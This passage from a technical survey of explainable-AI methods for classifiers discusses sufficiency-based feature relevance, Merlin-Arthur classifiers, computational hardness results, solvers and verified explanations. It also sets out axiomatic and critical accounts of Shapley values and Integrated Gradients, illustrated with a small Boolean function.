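Suppose x3 is rarely 1, so its replacement value is 1 with probability 0.1 instead of 1/2. Completely random inputs then give f = 1 with probability 0.925. This exceeds δ = 0.9, so no feature is relevant at (1,1,1). With fair coins, x1 and x2 are relevant for the same function, input and δ.

A fixed baseline can have an even larger effect. If 0 always replaces a missing feature, as when a method paints missing pixels black, removing everything yields (0,0,0), where f = 1, so the empty set has zero distortion. With (0,0,1) as the baseline, removing everything gives f = 0, and we need x1 and x2 again. The meaning of relevance under this definition therefore depends partly on the reference distribution. For the same photograph, the features that preserve the output when the rest are black can differ from those that preserve it when the rest are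 noise.

For images, Macdonald and colleagues used Gaussian noise with the mean and variance (or an approximation of the covariances) estimated from the training data. Other methods replace pixels with a constant or a blurred copy. Kolek and colleagues point out that all these choices can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. The network's output may be unreliable for a photograph of half a dog surrounded by noise, so the explanation may depend on behavior that would never occur in use.

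The Boolean function f shows how this happens. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in real data, and we keep x1 = 1. If we set x2 by a fair coin flip, half of the test inputs combine x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, which never occurs in real data, and f stays 1 with probability 3/4. If we instead draw x2 from its distribution given x1 = 1, it is always 1, so keeping x1 alone always preserves the output. The definition of Macdonald and colleagues corresponds to the coin flip, because it draws the replacement values independently of the features in S.

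The same choice arises for logic-based explanations. Marques-Silva observes that most work on them assumes all inputs are possible and equally likely. For a classifier of animals, these inputs include elephants with wings. The remedy is to require the guarantee only for inputs that satisfy stated constraints. With the constraint that x1 = x2, the set {x1} becomes an abductive explanation at (1,1,1). The constraints are seldom known in advance, but researchers can learn rules from the training data. Marques-Silva reports experiments in which such rules made abductive explanations shorter.

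For images, Kolek and colleagues suggest an inpainting network, a generative model that fills in the missing region to fit the visible part. In another paper of the same year, *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), they decide against using one. Their example is an inpainting model that always adds a car when the visible part shows a traffic light. If the explanation then leaves out the car, the car may have been unimportant, or the inpainting model may have restored it every time. They prefer simple noise because readers can tell what it does, although it doesn't represent the data accurately.

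Suppose a network responds only to cars and ignores traffic lights. If the inpainting model fills in cars around a traffic light, keeping the traffic light is enough to preserve the output, so a traffic light that has no effect on the network can be a correct explanation. This is a fair answer for someone who wants to know which part of a photograph is enough to predict the network's output, but it misleads someone who wants to know what the network responds to. Filling in with noise avoids this mistake but exposes the network to unnatural inputs. No choice of V seems to serve both purposes, so a better inpainting model would not resolve the objection.

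### Replacing the data model with an opponent

Natural replacements are also hard to draw correctly in practice, because we need to know the distribution of the missing pixels given the visible ones. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, say that no method provides a bound on how well a generative model captures this distribution. They instead train a different kind of classifier, for which they can prove something about the features without such a model.

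The classifier, Arthur, never receives the whole input. One selector, Merlin, sends it a small part chosen to make Arthur predict the correct class. Another selector, Morgana, sends parts chosen to make Arthur predict a wrong class. Arthur isn't told which selector sent the part, and it can answer "Don't know!".

Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from cheating. Suppose sea and sky each appear as often in pictures of boats as in pictures of islands. Merlin could send sea whenever the picture shows a boat and sky whenever it shows an island. Arthur would always be right, although neither feature is informative by itself. But Morgana could then send the sky from a boat picture, and Arthur would answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to stop trusting sea and sky, and Merlin has to find features that distinguish the classes.

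Wäldchen and colleagues measure two rates on test data and use them to bound the average precision of Merlin's features. Completeness is how often Arthur is right with Merlin's features, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to fool him. The precision of a feature is the share of inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the input from which Merlin chose it. This closely resembles the probability in the definition of a δ-relevant set, except that it uses real inputs instead of artificially completed ones and the true class instead of the network's output.

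Precision in turn gives a lower bound on how much information Merlin's features carry about the class. With two equally common classes, knowing the class provides 1 bit of information. If the average precision is 0.95, the features provide at least about 0.71 bits on average.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate a gap in the bound with fourteen pictures. One class contains six pictures with a single fish each and one picture with all six fruits. The other contains six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with all six fish. Merlin can send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur can trust him. This strategy fails only on the two pictures with six objects, or one case in seven. Yet every fish and every fruit appears exactly once in each class, so each feature has a precision of 0.5, which is chance level.

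They call this imbalance asymmetric feature correlation. It is high when features are crowded into a few inputs of one class but spread over many inputs of the other. One of their theorems avoids the problem by limiting its guarantee to most of the data, here the twelve pictures with a single object. Another includes the correlation in the bound. But the correlation is hard to calculate for complex data, and their general upper limit on it is the number of possible features in an input. For rectangular cut-outs of a fixed size, this is roughly the number of pixels, so the guarantee is weak. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which extends the approach to encoded concepts, assumes that the correlation stays below some constant.

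So the method replaces trust in a generative model with an assumption about correlations and reliance on a capable Morgana, since any Arthur looks sound against a weak opponent. The theory also covers only two classes so far, and the experiments used two small datasets. More importantly, the method applies to a classifier trained to play this game, so it can't be used to find which features an existing network used.

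### Which change counts, and in which features?

The distortion formula measures whether the score stays the same, which is not quite what "preserving the prediction" suggests. When outputs are only 0 or 1, a changed score is a changed decision, but real scores lie in between. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0.7. A set of features that always yields 0.9 has a distortion of ½ · 0.2² = 0.02, and so does a set that always yields 0.5, even though the first makes the network more confident in its decision and the second may overturn it.

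It also matters whether we measure changes in raw scores or in probabilities. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class, then convert these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If random replacement moves "dog" from 10 to 13 and "cat" from 2 to 5, the squared change in the raw score is 9, while the probabilities do not change. Macdonald and colleagues computed their maps from the raw score. In their work on image explanations, Kolek and colleagues tried several measures of the change in probabilities and found that the choice had no significant effect on the result, but this finding does not extend to raw scores.

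The choice of features makes more difference. Kolek and colleagues give the example of a classifier that takes a point in the plane as its input and depends mostly on the point's direction from the origin. In ordinary coordinates, keeping either the horizontal or the vertical position does little to preserve the output. If angle and distance describe the same point, keeping the angle is nearly enough. The model and the input are the same in both cases, yet a short explanation exists only in one of them. (The example changes two things at once, because the random replacements are uniform over a square in one case and over angles and distances in the other.)

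Their method CartoonX applies this idea to photographs. It represents a picture by wavelet coefficients, each of which records how brightness varies at a particular place and scale. A few large-scale coefficients can describe a broad smooth area, and a few more can add a sharp edge. CartoonX searches for a small set of coefficients that preserves the network's output when noise replaces the others, then converts this set back into a picture. The result has smooth regions with clear edges, like a cartoon, whereas selecting pixels directly tends to produce scattered dots.

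Kolek and colleagues describe CartoonX as answering a different question, which is what piecewise smooth part of the image is relevant to the classifier. They also report that CartoonX reaches lower distortion with fewer coefficients than established methods. That comparison needs some care because a single coarse wavelet coefficient affects a large area of the image, while a pixel affects only itself.

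Kolek and colleagues prefer wavelets because they think an explanation should be a simplified version of the input that is "interpretable to humans". This reason does not depend on the network. If a network relies on fine texture, which takes many wavelet coefficients to describe, the preference for few coefficients makes the explanation less likely to show it. Montavon and colleagues had changed LRP's rules when the heatmaps looked too diffuse. Kolek and colleagues put a similar preference into the definition, where readers can see it and object to it.

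### Does intuition come back in?

Defining relevance as what suffices to preserve the prediction still requires intuition, as the people who work on this definition acknowledge. In their account of the general framework, Kolek and colleagues say that a trustworthy method must "align intuition with mathematical rigor". Someone has to choose what replaces a missing feature, how much distortion to tolerate and what counts as a feature, and these choices don't follow from any theorem.

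The rate-distortion definition is only partly better than LIME, with its adjustable neighbourhood width. The definition is just as sensitive to its settings, as x3 showed when its replacement value was rarely 1. But its settings have a meaning that people can discuss before they see a map. "These pixels preserve the decision in 95% of cases when noise of this kind replaces the rest" is a claim about the network that anybody can check by running it.

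The point at which researchers rely on intuition matters more. If they fix the replacement, the tolerance and the features in advance, they can find that a map is wrong even though it looks right, but if they adjust these choices until the map highlights the boat, they are judging maps by eye again. The two approaches are hard to separate in practice. Macdonald and colleagues set the parameter that balances distortion against the number of features by a search on a single image from each dataset. This left little room to adjust the definition to suit each new map, but one image of a handwritten digit helped determine how much counted as relevant in all the others.

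## What use is a definition that cannot be computed exactly?

For the Boolean function with three features, a short table was enough to find the smallest δ-relevant set. For d features, the full table has 2^d rows, one for each set, and the row for a set S requires an average over 2^(d−|S|) ways of filling in the other features. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so no computer could fill in its table, even if each pixel could only be black or white.

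Wäldchen and colleagues proved that no fast method of avoiding the table works for every function, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are false.

### Searching for sets and computing probabilities

The problem is to decide, given a function written as a logical formula, an input x and a number k, whether there is a δ-relevant set with at most k features. For every δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, this problem is complete for the complexity class NP^PP.

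NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes a logical formula true. There may be a huge number of assignments, but checking one is easy. PP contains majority problems, such as whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. Checking a few assignments doesn't settle this, because the majority may be as slim as a single assignment.

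NP^PP combines NP and PP. It contains the problems for which a computer could quickly check a proposed solution if it could get answers to PP problems instantly. "Complete" means that a problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. For relevance, the NP part comes from searching through the possible sets, and the PP part from deciding whether a given set reaches the probability δ.

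To prove hardness, Wäldchen and colleagues start from a known NP^PP-complete problem, which asks whether we can set the first k variables of a formula so that most settings of the rest make it true. In the relevance problem, we can't choose values, only which of the values in x to keep. So they give each of the k variables a twin, and let x contain a 0 for the variable and a 1 for its twin. Keeping the variable then amounts to choosing 0, and keeping its twin to choosing 1. An extra part of the function makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1 whenever twins disagree, so those cases don't affect the majority.

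The proof leaves out δ = 1 because that case requires a guarantee, which is easier to check than a probability. A single counterexample refutes a guarantee, so no counting is needed.

The PP part matters less in practice, because it comes from sets whose probability is extremely close to δ. Suppose we allow either answer for sets with a probability between δ − γ and δ. We can then draw 2 ln(3)/γ² random completions of the input (rounded up), count how often the output stays the same, and accept the set if the fraction is at least δ − γ/2. This test is wrong at most one time in three, and we can make errors as rare as we like by repeating it and taking a majority vote. For γ = 0.1, each test uses 220 completions, regardless of how many features the input has.

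At (1,1,1), with δ = 0.7 and γ = 0.1, the test should accept x1 alone (probability 0.75) and reject x3 alone (0.25). The empty set has a probability of 0.625, which falls in the gap between δ − γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.7, so the test may either accept or reject it. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that this leeway matters little, since the choice of δ is somewhat arbitrary.

BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly with such a bounded error. The gap therefore lowers the difficulty from NP^PP to NP^BPP, but the search through the sets is still necessary.

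### Why a rough answer is also hard to guarantee

Most users wouldn't mind if a relevant set were somewhat larger than necessary. An algorithm has approximation factor c if its answer is never more than c times the smallest possible size. Keeping all d features trivially achieves a factor of d. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1, even with the probability gap. P = NP would mean that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and hardly any computer scientists believe this is true.

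The proof turns any SAT problem into a relevance problem. Take a formula F with n variables, and build a new function as follows:

1. Replace each variable of F by q new features joined by AND, so that the variable counts as 1 only if all q features are 1.
2. Add a second route to an output of 1, which is open only if all of m + p further features are 1.
3. Let the input x consist entirely of 1s, so that the output is 1 through the second route.

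A variable stays 1 if we keep its group of q features, and otherwise almost always becomes 0, because q fair coins will almost never all come up 1. Choosing which groups to keep therefore amounts to choosing an assignment for F. If some assignment makes F true, we can preserve the output by keeping at most nq features. If no assignment does, only the second route can preserve the output, and unless we keep more than m features, that requires at least p coins to all come up 1. In the proof, p is large enough that the probability of this is below δ.

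Suppose F has 10 variables and δ = 0.9. Then q = 7 and p = 1 are enough, and we can choose any m, say a million. The smallest relevant set has at most 70 features if F is satisfiable and more than a million if it isn't. An algorithm that was always within a factor of 10,000 would return at most 700,000 features in the first case and more than a million in the second, so we could tell from its answer whether F is satisfiable. With only 10 variables we could try all 1,024 assignments, but the same construction works for formulas with thousands of variables, where a fast method would be a major breakthrough.

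Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly, but Wäldchen and colleagues note that efficient approximation algorithms exist in some cases. We can define both Shapley values and relevant sets using the average output when we fix some features and randomise the rest. But a Shapley value is itself an average, so we can estimate it from a random sample, whereas a random sample of sets will probably miss the smallest relevant one.

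Shapley values are harder to estimate for images than this contrast suggests. Sampling keeps the absolute error small, while the theorem about relevant sets concerns a ratio. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, counting each colour channel separately. If these features split a score of 1, each gets less than 0.00001 on average, so an estimate accurate to within 0.01 gives almost no information about a typical pixel.

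### A solver without a guarantee

Macdonald and colleagues replaced the search for a set with a smoother problem. Instead of keeping or dropping feature i, their method gives it a score s_i between 0 and 1 and blends its original value with a random one:

y_i = s_i · x_i + (1 − s_i) · n_i

Here n_i comes from the reference distribution. The method then looks for the scores that minimise

D(s) + λ · Σ s_i

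where D(s) is the distortion of the blended input and λ sets the price of relevance. A larger λ leads to lower scores.

To minimise this, the solver needs D(s) and its slopes. The distortion depends only on the mean and variance of the classifier score under random blending, since

D(s) = ½ · (f(x) − mean of f(y))² + ½ · variance of f(y)

Sampling could estimate both, but Macdonald and colleagues worried that it might be too slow for large inputs. They used assumed density filtering, which passes an approximate distribution through the network one layer at a time, treating each layer's inputs as Gaussian (bell-shaped). Multiplying by weights and adding biases keeps them Gaussian, but the rectified linear unit doesn't, because it turns all negative values into 0. The method therefore calculates the mean and variance after this step and continues with a Gaussian that matches them. For example,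 if a neuron's Gaussian input has mean 0 and variance 1, its output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. One version of the method tracks correlations between neurons approximately, and a simpler one ignores them.

The solver then uses projected gradient descent. It repeatedly changes the scores in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, and sets any score below 0 to 0 and any score above 1 to 1. It stops at a stationary point, where small changes no longer lower the objective.

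A stationary point need not be the best solution, even for the Boolean function. Take its network form at (1,1,1) with fair coins and λ = 0.1, and suppose we can compute all averages exactly. Macdonald and colleagues started their solver with a score of 0.2 for every feature. From there, small steps reduce the score of x3 to 0 and leave x1 and x2 at 0.2:

| Scores of x1, x2, x3 | Distortion | Objective |
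|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0 (where the solver stops) | 0.143 | 0.183 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.094 | 0.194 |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0 (the best solution) | 0.027 | 0.173 |
| 1, 1, 0 (the set of x1 and x2) | 0 | 0.2 |

The solver can't reach the best solution because the scores between its own solution and the best one are worse. Both solutions rank the features in the same order, so a user who looked only at the ranking would see no difference. But a feature with a score of 0.73 is 73% original value and 27% noise, and the original definition doesn't include such mixtures. If the scores have to be 0 or 1, the best choice at this λ is the empty set, with an objective of 0.1875.

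The solver is not guaranteed to find the smallest set, or even one whose size is within a known factor of the smallest. Macdonald and colleagues also do not bound the error that the Gaussian assumption introduces into the distortion.

A later solver, described in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021), gives more control over how much counts as relevant. It limits the sum of the scores to a number k and minimises the distortion within that limit. At each step, it uses the slopes to pick up to k features whose scores, if raised, would reduce the distortion fastest. It then moves those features' scores part of the way towards 1 and all other scores part of the way towards 0. This solver also finds only stationary points, but users don't have to guess which λ will produce the desired amount of relevance.

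They ran it on digits with 784 features and photographs with 150,528, and report that a few iterations, taking seconds, gave accurate maps. Raising k mostly added features to those already selected. This consistency is encouraging, although a solver could also return to the same mediocre region at every k. Another variant optimises the order of all features directly, using a matrix with a row and a column for every feature. The matrix has about 600,000 entries for a digit and 23 billion for a photograph, and they used this variant only on the digits.

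### Easier models and easier questions

Another response to hardness is to restrict the model. A decision tree tests one feature at a time along a path to an answer, so we can compute the exact probability of each path and add up the probabilities of the paths that agree with the features we keep. This removes the PP part of the difficulty. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, show that for decision trees the question about sets of size k is in NP, which puts it within reach of existing solvers.

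They also change the definition to make it easier still to compute. They limit the probability that a random input both matches the features in S and gets a different output, rather than the probability that the output changes given a match. Keeping more features can never raise this joint probability. For the Boolean function at (1,1,1), it is 3/8 with no features kept and still 3/8 with x3 kept, whereas keeping x3 raised the probability under the original definition. We can therefore drop features one at a time, in polynomial time, and be sure that no superfluous ones remain.

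A drawback of the new definition is that the joint probability can be tiny even if most matching inputs get a different output, because a random input rarely matches a long list of features. In an example with nine binary features, Izza and colleagues keep two, calculate a joint error of 0.027, and conclude that over 97% of matching inputs get the same prediction. But only a quarter of random inputs match both features, so by their figures the error among matching inputs could be as high as 11%.

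Their experiments show the same problem on real data. They used trees with up to 9,969 nodes and datasets with 12 to 41 features. On the dataset with 41 features, a tolerance of zero gave explanations with 11.4 features on average, all of which guaranteed the prediction. A tolerance of 0.05 reduced the average to 2.8 features, but these preserved the prediction only 38.7% of the time. Anchor, a heuristic that also looks for features that preserve the prediction, did worse with 23.1% and took over 10 seconds on average, compared with under half a second. (The slowest run of the new method took 4.14 seconds, although Izza and colleagues write that it never needed more than one.)

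For neural networks, researchers have made more progress with guarantees than with exact probabilities. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the basic procedure, which uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's classification stays the same for all possible values of certain features. We start with every feature fixed, then free one at a time and use the verifier to check whether the features still fixed guarantee the classification. If they do, we leave that feature free. The features that remain fixed at the end form an abductive explanation, though not always the smallest one.

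This takes one query per feature, so 784 for a digit and 150,528 for a colour photograph, and each query can be hard. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the classical exact verifiers scale "only to small-to-medium models", though newer ones that repeatedly split the problem into cases scale to larger ones. Other work on verified explanations includes *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) and *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026).

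In a neural additive model with two classes, we don't need to search through combinations of features to find the smallest set that guarantees a decision. The model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results, so we can work out separately how far each feature could pull the total towards the other class if it were free to vary. We free the features with the least pull first and stop when freeing one more could change the decision, and the features still fixed are the smallest set. However, the model can't represent an interaction such as x1 AND x2.

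A different kind of guarantee can be computed for much larger networks. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify maps from 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including the 152-layer ResNet-152 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They add random noise to a picture many times, compute a map for each noisy copy, and label each pixel by whether it ranks in the top K%. If a pixel gets the same label in more than a fraction τ of the copies, its label in the combined map is guaranteed not to change under any sufficiently small change to the picture. For τ = 0.75, the picture can change by up to about two thirds of the noise level. Because they estimate the fractions by sampling, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

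This certifies that a map is stable, which doesn't imply that the highlighted pixels suffice for the decision. A method that highlighted the top left corner of every picture would be certified as perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by deleting the certified pixels and recording how far the network's confidence drops. These certificates can be computed for modern image classifiers partly because they don't address the harder question of whether the highlighted pixels suffice.

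### Does hardness justify heuristics?

Macdonald and colleagues write that their hardness results justify "the use of heuristic methods". This is a reasonable defence of their own solver, which tries to minimise the distortion but doesn't guarantee finding the smallest set. No fast algorithm could guarantee that for every function, so the lack of a guarantee is not in itself a reason to reject the solver.

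The argument is weaker as a general defence of heuristics. Hardness results concern the worst case, as Wäldchen and colleagues stress, and people regularly solve problems that are NP-hard in general. The function in their proof has a million features that matter only if all of them are 1, and nothing suggests that trained networks are like this. Marques-Silva calls it a misconception that computationally hard problems can't be solved at scale. Modern SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and for random forests, which combine many decision trees, he reports that formal explanations were faster to compute than heuristic ones. Exact methods have yet to be shown to work for large neural networks, but whether they can has to be tested by experiment, since it can't be settled by a worst-case theorem.

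A bigger problem is that the difficulty of solving a problem exactly doesn't show that any particular heuristic approximates the solution. Finding the shortest route through a thousand cities is hard, which justifies a delivery company in using a fairly short route, but not in visiting the cities in alphabetical order. LRP's rules for passing relevance back through a network don't refer to distortion, so the difficulty of minimising distortion doesn't justify using LRP. Its maps may still have low distortion, but someone has to measure it to find out.

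The inapproximability theorem makes heuristics harder to justify. A proof that a fast algorithm always comes reasonably close to the smallest set would be a good reason to trust it, but the theorem rules out such a proof for general networks unless P = NP. A heuristic can still be supported by evidence from particular networks and inputs, or by a proof for a restricted class of models. Macdonald and colleagues say they could have restricted the problem but chose a heuristic instead. Izza and colleagues, responding to the NP^PP result, restricted the model and relaxed the definition.

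The definition is still useful without an exact algorithm, because we can estimate how well a proposed set meets it. For any set S, however it was found, we can fix its features, randomise the others and count how often the prediction stays the same. About 6,600 random completions are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.02 with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features. If a solver returns 50 pixels that are supposed to preserve a decision 95% of the time, and the true figure is 70%, this test will reveal the error. The same sampling can check the distortion that assumed density filtering calculates.

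Checking that a set is the smallest is much harder. If another method finds 30 pixels that do as well as the 50, we know that the 50 were not minimal, but if nobody finds a smaller set, there may still be one. For small inputs we can try every set. 20 features have about a million subsets, few enough to estimate the probability for each one and see how far a heuristic's answer is from the best. For a photograph we can only compare heuristics with one another, and all their answers may be far from the smallest set.

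## Do axioms settle which relevance scores are correct?

A theorem might settle which scores are correct without anyone finding a smallest set. It would start from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable scores must have, and prove that only one scoring method satisfies them all. Anyone who accepts the axioms must then accept that method's scores, even if the resulting map looks odd. Much of the reputation of Shapley values and Integrated Gradients is based on arguments of this kind.

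### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley published his solution to the game theory problem of how players should divide what they earn together in 1953. It requires a value function v, which gives the amount each group of players, or coalition, would earn by itself. When researchers apply it to a classifier, the features are the players, and v(S) is usually the average classifier score when the features in S keep their values and random values replace the others. Lundberg and Lee popularised this version in 2017 with the software tool SHAP, so the values are often called SHAP scores.

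With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φ_i is the average change in value when feature i joins the features already in place.

Take f = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) at (1,1,1), and let v(S) be the expected output given the features in S, minus the overall mean of 5/8. With fair coins as replacements, the changes are:

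| Features already in place | Total weight | x1 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| one other | 1/3 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| both others | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

So x1 gets (1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2)/3 = 7/24. By symmetry x2 also gets 7/24, and x3 gets −5/24.

Four axioms lead to these numbers:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the value of the full set of features. Here 7/24 + 7/24 − 5/24 = 3/8, which is the output of 1 minus the mean of 5/8.
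- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- The rule for unused features: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

The four axioms allow only one set of scores because we can write every value function v in exactly one way as a sum of terms, each of which counts only when every feature in a particular group is present. For f, the terms are 1/8 for x1, 1/8 for x2, −3/8 for x3, 1/8 for each of the three pairs, and 1/8 for all three features together. Features outside a group get nothing from its term, by the rule for unused features, and the members split it equally, by symmetry and completeness. By linearity, each feature's score is the sum of its shares, so x1 again gets 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/24 = 7/24.

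### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, compares the input x with a single baseline x', such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averages the slopes along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

This avoids a problem with the plain gradient, which gave every feature of the Boolean network a score of zero at (1,1,0). With the baseline (0,0,1), Integrated Gradients gives the features scores of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, because the output changes along the path from the baseline to the input.

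These scores add up to f(x) − f(x'), so they are complete. Scores from any other path between the baseline and the input are also complete, but some paths treat interchangeable features differently. Suppose we go from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) by raising x3 first, then x1, then x2. The output falls from 1 to 0 in the first step, stays at 0 in the second and returns to 1 in the third, so x1 scores 0, x2 scores 1 and x3 scores −1, even though x1 and x2 play the same part in f. The straight-line path respects symmetry, giving 1/2 to both x1 and x2 and −1 to x3.

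### What the axioms do not choose

Shapley's theorem starts from a value function and says nothing about where it comes from. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, stress that the Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen this function. Here are the Shapley values of f at (1,1,1) for four choices:

| What replaces the absent features | x1 | x2 | x3 |
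|---|---|---|---|
| independent fair coins | 7/24 | 7/24 | −5/24 |
| the baseline (0,0,0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| the baseline (0,0,1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| fair coins, but x1 and x2 always agree | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/12 |

Each row satisfies all four axioms. In one row, x3 has the largest of the three scores in absolute value, and in another its score is zero.

The last row uses the conditional value function, under which keeping x1 also determines x2. The other rows use the marginal value function, which ignores this dependence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two functions agree only when the features are independent.

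The conditional function also weakens the rule for unused features. Suppose that a network returns x1 and that x2 always equals x1 in the data. Knowing x2 is then as good as knowing x1, so each gets half the credit, although the network ignores x2. This doesn't violate the axiom, which applies only to features that add nothing to v. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that found large conditional SHAP scores for completely irrelevant features.

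Even with the same baseline, two methods can satisfy the axioms and give different scores. For the baseline (0,0,0), Integrated Gradients gives 1/2, 1/2 and −1, while the Shapley values are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. Both sets of scores are complete and symmetric, and both methods are linear and give unused features zero. The scores differ because Shapley's proof assumes that they depend only on v, which here is the network's output at the eight combinations of 0 and 1. Integrated Gradients also uses the outputs in between, and for a feature such as "has the patient had a seizure", there is no fact about what the output at one half should be. If we replace the network with the formula 1 − x3 + x1·x2·x3, which has the same values at all eight combinations, Integrated Gradients also gives 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3.

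*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The example suggests this is a little optimistic, since people who agree on these four axioms may still have to choose between methods, and then between value functions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, call Shapley values a cornerstone of the field but say they have multiplied into competing forms.

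### The case that Shapley values mislead

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) tested how well the SHAP tool approximates exact Shapley values, using a restricted class of classifiers for which a fast exact algorithm exists. The tool's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact ranking. Huang and Marques-Silva then compared the exact values with abductive explanations, the minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction, and concluded that the exact values were also unsound.

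Under one definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. At (1,1,1), the only abductive explanation of f's output is {x1, x2}. So x3 is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is −5/24.

Létoffé and colleagues give a more disturbing example with two binary features. The model outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 3/2 if x2 = 1 and −1/2 if x2 = 0. At the input (1,1), x1 alone guarantees the output, so changing x2 has no effect. But x1 has a Shapley value of 0, and x2 has a Shapley value of 1/4.

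The score is zero because it averages two changes that cancel. The mean output is 3/4, so learning x1 first raises the expected output by 1/4, to 1. If we already know that x2 = 1, the expected output is 5/4, and learning x1 lowers it by 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same defect, so it isn't limited to discrete outputs.

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that Boolean functions with misleading Shapley values exist for any number of features above two or three. They also object that the definition of these values is "purely axiomatic", since nobody has proved that it captures a property related to explanation.

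*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) measures how often an irrelevant feature gets a larger score, in absolute value, than a relevant one. This happened for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to the meningitis tree discussed earlier, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. For decision diagrams built from five public datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested. We can infer little from these rates about neural networks on real data, because all of these models are small and the calculation assumes that every combination of feature values is equally likely. The rates do show that examples are easy to find.

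### Evidence against a decision

One reply is that x3 = 1 lowers the expected score from 5/8 to 1/4, and the negative Shapley value reflects this drop. Abductive explanations use a different criterion for relevance, so x3 can be relevant under one method and not the other.

The meningitis tree diagnoses one patient with the disease, and either of two sets of features guarantees this diagnosis: being over five and living in a rural area, or being over five and not vomiting. The patient also has no petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin. This feature is in neither set, so it is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is −0.143, about three times the size of the 0.045 for living in a rural area. Petechiae alone would have guaranteed the diagnosis in this tree, and their absence closes that route, just as x3 = 1 closes a route in f. The missing spots therefore matter to a doctor who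 wants to know what counted against the diagnosis, but not to one who wants to know what guaranteed it.

Huang and Marques-Silva expect the two approaches to agree because both measure how features contribute to explanations. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* defends the definition of irrelevance, which comes from 1990s research on logical abduction. It points out that counting only the smallest explanations, instead of all minimal ones, would not make any irrelevant feature relevant. This defends the definition well as an account of what suffices for a prediction, but it doesn't establish that evidence against a prediction is irrelevant in every sense. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading unless they are zero for all the irrelevant features and no others, so any nonzero score for counterevidence is misleading by definition.

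The reply is less convincing for the two-feature model, where x1 moved the expected output whichever feature came first but still scored zero. The score is correct as an average, but anyone who takes it to mean "no effect" will be wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 *Nature* study of cancer trials that interpreted scores this way, inferring from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

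Defenders of SHAP have mostly argued that it is useful. Létoffé and colleagues quote one paper that admits the limitations but points to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour, which is true, although the discoveries would give SHAP some support if other evidence confirmed them. A newsletter article, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for the view that nobody should use such methods until we have perfectly defined what they measure. It accepts the criticisms of SHAP and other methods, but mostly as guidance for future research.

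### Replacing the value function

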